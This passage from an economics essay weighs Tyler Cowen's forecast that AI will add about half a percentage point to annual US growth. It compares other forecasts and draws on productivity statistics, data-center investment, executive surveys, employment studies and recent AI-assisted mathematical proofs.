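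Markets can also be wrong. According to Real Investment Advice, the ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the internet boom. US growth over the following decade was disappointing.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues conclude that the net effect could go either way. Lange's page shows the S&P 500 at about 7,292 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 at about 26,887, roughly a fifth and a quarter higher than when Cowen published his post in February 2025. These are good returns for 22 months, but they don't suggest that investors expect explosive growth.

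### Other forecasts

Some published forecasts give a yearly rate and others give a total, so they are easy to misread. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. As Cunningham explains, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would profit from automating 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of labor costs on each would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel used the same method with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on evidence about much weaker AI.

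Conversable Economist quotes a 2026 report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how much AI could add to annual growth in labor productivity. The report estimates up to 1.3 percentage points if AI improves and spreads as quickly as mobile phones did, and 0.2 to 0.4 points if adoption is slow. The underlying study gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for the US, and Cowen's half point is close to the slow-adoption end.

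In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast that US growth ten years later would be 3% in a bad case and 5% in a good one. His reasons for not going higher were much like Cowen's: the fast-moving part of the economy is small, health care is slow, and AI companies keep underestimating the physical world. Cowen repeated his half-point estimate but said 5% would be his upper bound, so he is evidently much less certain than the estimate alone would lead readers to think.

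Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Each scenario specifies how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much more productive it makes them. In the modest scenario, people do 4% of all work with AI and are about 35% more productive at that work. The figures are 12% and about 57% in the substantial scenario, and 30% and about 120% in the extreme one. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and AI's effect on research adds little by 2030.

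| Forecast | Period | Extra growth a year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| OECD, for the US | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4% to 14% |
| Cowen | 10 years | 0.5 points | 5% |
| Clark | Ten years out | 0.8 to 2.8 points | Not given |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | 0.4 points | 1.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | 3.4 points | 8.3% |
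| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | 13.4 points | 32.4% |

Acemoglu and the OECD forecast productivity, while the others forecast GDP. The extra growth given for the three scenarios is for the final year only, and most of the gain comes after 2027. Cowen's boost of about half a percentage point a year would take about 16 years to produce the total gain in the substantial scenario.

The modest scenario's growth of 2.4% is similar to Cowen's forecast, but the scenario assumes modest AI, while Cowen assumes extremely capable AI that people are slow to use. In the model, the gain depends on the share of work done with AI multiplied by the productivity gain on that work. If AI is as powerful as in the extreme scenario, getting only the modest scenario's gain requires people to use it for about 1.5% of all work in 2030, barely more than in mid-2026, so there would have to be almost no further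 adoption. Cowen could reply that the gain on each task will stay small because people remain the weakest part of the team, and this is probably the real difference between his view and the model. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

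### Does Cowen still side with the experts?

Cowen trusts AI researchers on the technology and economists on how it spreads. Both groups now agree with his forecast that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group is growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

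But those medians allow for the possibility that AI will disappoint, which Cowen doesn't expect. When asked about rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts in the survey forecast substantial economic effects. Moll and Imas, who share Cowen's optimism about the technology, find 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Cowen's number is now conventional, but it is somewhat low among people who share his view of how capable AI will become.

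## Evidence from productivity and employment data

### Productivity since 2023

If AI is making workers more productive, labor productivity (output per hour worked) should eventually grow faster. In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. A government revision had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but output had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Brynjolfsson thinks new technologies follow a J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money reorganizing, which hides the early gains, and then enter a "harvest phase". He believes that phase has begun, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

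In the Marginal Revolution post *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, Cowen quoted the estimate and said caution about such statistics is fine, "but they hardly push the other way." If AI caused the entire 1.3-point increase, its effect would already be more than twice his forecast.

The official figures came in lower. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth at 2.2% for 2025 as a whole, though at 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which is closer to Brynjolfsson's number. The November release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these figures for businesses outside farming:

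| Period | Productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. These figures cover only about 76% of GDP because they leave out government and nonprofits, which Cowen counts in the slow half of the economy. If productivity there didn't change, the extra 0.7 points would add about half a point to overall growth. That matches Cowen's forecast, but nearly half of the period came before ChatGPT, and 2.2% is also the average since 1947. Cowen's forecast is also about output, which has grown more slowly since 2024.

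*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the pickup in productivity to changes in staffing rather than AI. It says firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and later let hours fall back relative to output. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

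CSIS also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries held down hours after 2022 or saw productivity speed up. Hours growth tended to slow most in industries that had kept more surplus workers. This is good evidence against a large AI effect by 2024, but the industry data end that year, before AI agents could do much.

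If firms were only shedding surplus workers, productivity growth should fade once they finish. The decline from 3.2% to 2.1% in the table fits that explanation and is some evidence against a harvest phase. However, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter is weak evidence because the estimates are revised. The bureau has raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% and will revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

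Other economists also doubt that AI has raised productivity much so far. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, published in his newsletter The Overshoot, Klein (2026) calculated that output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2% higher than a year earlier, only slightly above the trend from 2004 to 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread, although they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

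The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was once skeptical too. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Furman accepted Brynjolfsson's reading in March. In November, Furman still believed that AI was raising productivity a little, but he called the signs "debatable and not large" (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*).

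### Why building data centers is different

Most of Furman's article is about how AI spending affects demand. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. But using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Data center spending is above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it has added much less than that to GDP, mainly because about 1 point goes on imported equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add the equipment as investment and then subtract it as an import. The boom in AI shares has also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%, or a little under 0.3 points a year since mid-2024.

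Furman's earlier work made data center investment look more important. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his calculation that growth in early 2025 would have almost vanished without investment in data centers and information technology. Subtracting that investment without also subtracting the imports that supplied it exaggerates its contribution, which probably explains much of the contrast.

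The data center boom adds to GDP growth only while spending is rising. If companies spend $840 billion this year and the same next year, GDP stays higher, but data centers add nothing to next year's growth. Furman estimates that if spending levels off at the rate expected for the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom, and will stay that much higher. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second.

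Productivity gains, by contrast, last after construction ends. If AI lets an accounting firm do its audits in half the hours, the firm keeps that gain, and the next improvement adds to it. Cowen's forecast depends on gains like these continuing for decades, so neither a year of 2.5% growth during a building boom nor a slump in construction would show whether it is right.

### What executives expect

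The economist Nick Bloom and colleagues added questions about AI to existing surveys of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, most of them run by central banks. Nearly 6,000 executives answered. According to *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Bloom gave in February 2026, the respondents are mainly chief executives and finance chiefs. Their answers stay private, so they have little reason to exaggerate. The researchers also compared executives' past sales forecasts with actual sales and found that the forecasts were accurate.

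Bloom reported that 91% of executives saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, but only 39% expected none over the next three. According to Imas's summary of the working paper, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or just under half a point a year, which is almost exactly Cowen's figure. But they expect output to rise by only 0.8%, or less than 0.3 points a year, because they plan to employ 0.7% fewer people. In his talk, Bloom gave a higher average gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75 points a year.

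This is some of the better evidence for a near-term boost of roughly Cowen's size, but it is much weaker evidence about the following 30 years. Accurate sales forecasts don't show that executives can predict the effects of a new technology, and existing firms can't report on startups that may replace them. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

A separate survey of nearly 750 US finance chiefs, also in Imas's review, found gains sooner. Their revenue figures implied that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. If these estimates are right, AI's contribution has already passed half a point a year in much of the economy, which is hard to reconcile with the official slowdown unless something else is lowering productivity.

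### Saved hours and new goods

When workers use the time AI saves them for leisure, official productivity figures don't change, because the government calculates hours worked mostly from the hours employers pay for. Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that workers don't report the spare time to their boss.

Imas describes two studies that fit this account. In a 2024 survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5–6% of their working hours, or about 1.4% averaged over all workers. If all of that time had gone into extra output, the gain would have equaled nearly three years of the extra growth Cowen forecasts. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Many workers reported saving time, but two years after ChatGPT's release their earnings and recorded hours had changed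 by no more than 2%, if at all.

People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers were 19% slower with AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

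New goods are a bigger problem for the statistics. Suppose 60,000 Americans a year buy a pill that cures pancreatic cancer, at $50,000 each. The sales come to $3 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP, and lower spending on hospital care might offset that. If each patient gains ten years of life, valued at $100,000 a year, the benefit is $60 billion, twenty times the sales.

But GDP also largely missed the value of antibiotics and vaccines, so the historical growth rate of 2% leaves out such benefits. Cowen's argument therefore requires AI's unmeasured benefits to be unusually large. He has some reason to expect this, since he thinks many of the best uses of AI will be in medicine. In his Free Press column *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, Cowen (2026) said it wouldn't surprise him if health care grew from just under 20% of the US economy to over 30% within several decades.

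Several years of 5% growth would refute the half-point forecast, however much the statistics leave out. Cowen's larger claim, that AI will transform the world, is much harder to test, because fast growth would support it but slow growth wouldn't count against it. When Sana's Hellermark asked for a better measure, Cowen answered, "What life is like." Life expectancy and surveys of how people spend their time would be more precise measures.

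Hidden leisure could also lead people to overestimate AI's progress. If employers noticed the spare time and gave workers more to do, measured productivity would jump without any improvement in AI. The jump would be temporary, since employers can only reclaim each saved hour once.

### Jobs

Cowen said in his May 2026 keynote that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, according to Lichtenberg. One of his reasons is comparative advantage. Even if AI could do every task better than people, computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use AI where its advantage was largest and leave other work to humans. He also argued on EconTalk that producing more goods creates the income to buy them. Even if both arguments are right, people could all have work and still earn less than they do now.

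In the Free Press column, Cowen predicts many new jobs in running experiments, because he expects AI to produce far more ideas for drugs, batteries and teaching methods than anyone can test by simulation. He also expects more hands-on jobs in energy, and he told Sana's Hellermark that old people will still want human care.

Cowen thinks successful lawyers, consultants and financiers are likely to lose out from AI. On EconTalk, he imagined a consulting partner going from $1.4 million a year to $300,000 at an energy company in Houston. That is still a high income, but Cowen thinks losing status hurts more than gaining it helps, and he worries about how such an influential group would vote.

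So far, the US as a whole shows no sign of mass job loss. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, points out that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job is close to its record high. Software developers are growing as a share of employment, although AI now writes much of their code. These figures rule out a large net loss of jobs from any cause, but they don't show how many jobs AI has destroyed or created, because gains and losses could offset each other.

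Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have stronger evidence about AI specifically. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025 to compare workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. Imas reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 15–16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed fairly stable. The result holds after they account for shocks to whole firms, so it doesn't simply reflect young people working at struggling companies.

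Other researchers found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT. The Stanford team found in a later note that the link between exposure and falling employment becomes statistically significant only in 2024, a more plausible time for AI to have had an effect. Cowen's column cites a study that found working from home mattered more than AI exposure for young workers' troubles. The Danish researchers found no change in hiring of early-career workers at firms that encouraged chatbots. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in the US, but nobody has established how much.

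The young workers in these studies are not the people Cowen expects to lose most. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives a plausible reason why junior workers might be more exposed than senior ones. He thinks AI could do 95% of his work as a junior economist in the Clinton White House, which was mostly analysis and writing. It could not replace him as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, because that job was largely meetings, briefings and persuasion. By the same reasoning, a law partner who spends the day with clients is safer than an associate who drafts documents. Cowen could still be right about partners' incomes if those depend on billing clients for the associates' hours.

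### Mathematics and the pace of AI research

Cowen's 2026 prediction that AI would solve many of the Millennium Prize problems soon began to come true. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released an AI proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) described in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

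These are extraordinary achievements, but they have little direct economic value so far, as Cowen expected. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under certain conditions. Engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions, and the proof doesn't make those solutions faster to compute or more accurate.

A theoretical breakthrough can also make almost no practical difference. Suppose AI finds a way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the number of steps grows with the length of the list to the power 1.9992 instead of 2. Even for a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method might require.

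The proofs are consistent with both Cowen's forecast and forecasts of explosive growth. Skeptics of Cowen's forecast can argue that the proofs are a sign of what AI will soon do elsewhere, and Carollo and colleagues cite Navier–Stokes as an example of AI speeding up research. But mathematics is unusually free of the obstacles Cowen emphasizes, because a computer can check a proof without patients, laboratories or a regulator's approval. He told Hellermark that science without experiments would be "pretty uncapped", but that he was far from convinced most sciences could rely on simulation in the next 20 or 30 years.

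Progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel moved up his forecast for superintelligence in 2026. Earlier that year, he thought it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Cowen can accept most of this without raising his forecast, because he already assumes that AI will become extremely capable. But faster AI research could also lead to better robots and better simulations, which would remove some of the bottlenecks his forecast depends on. If Patel is right about 2030 and growth is still near 2.5% in the mid-2030s, Cowen will have much stronger evidence than he has today. If growth instead reaches 5% or more by then and stays there after the data center boom ends, that would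 be strong evidence that he underestimated how quickly capable AI can get around slow institutions.
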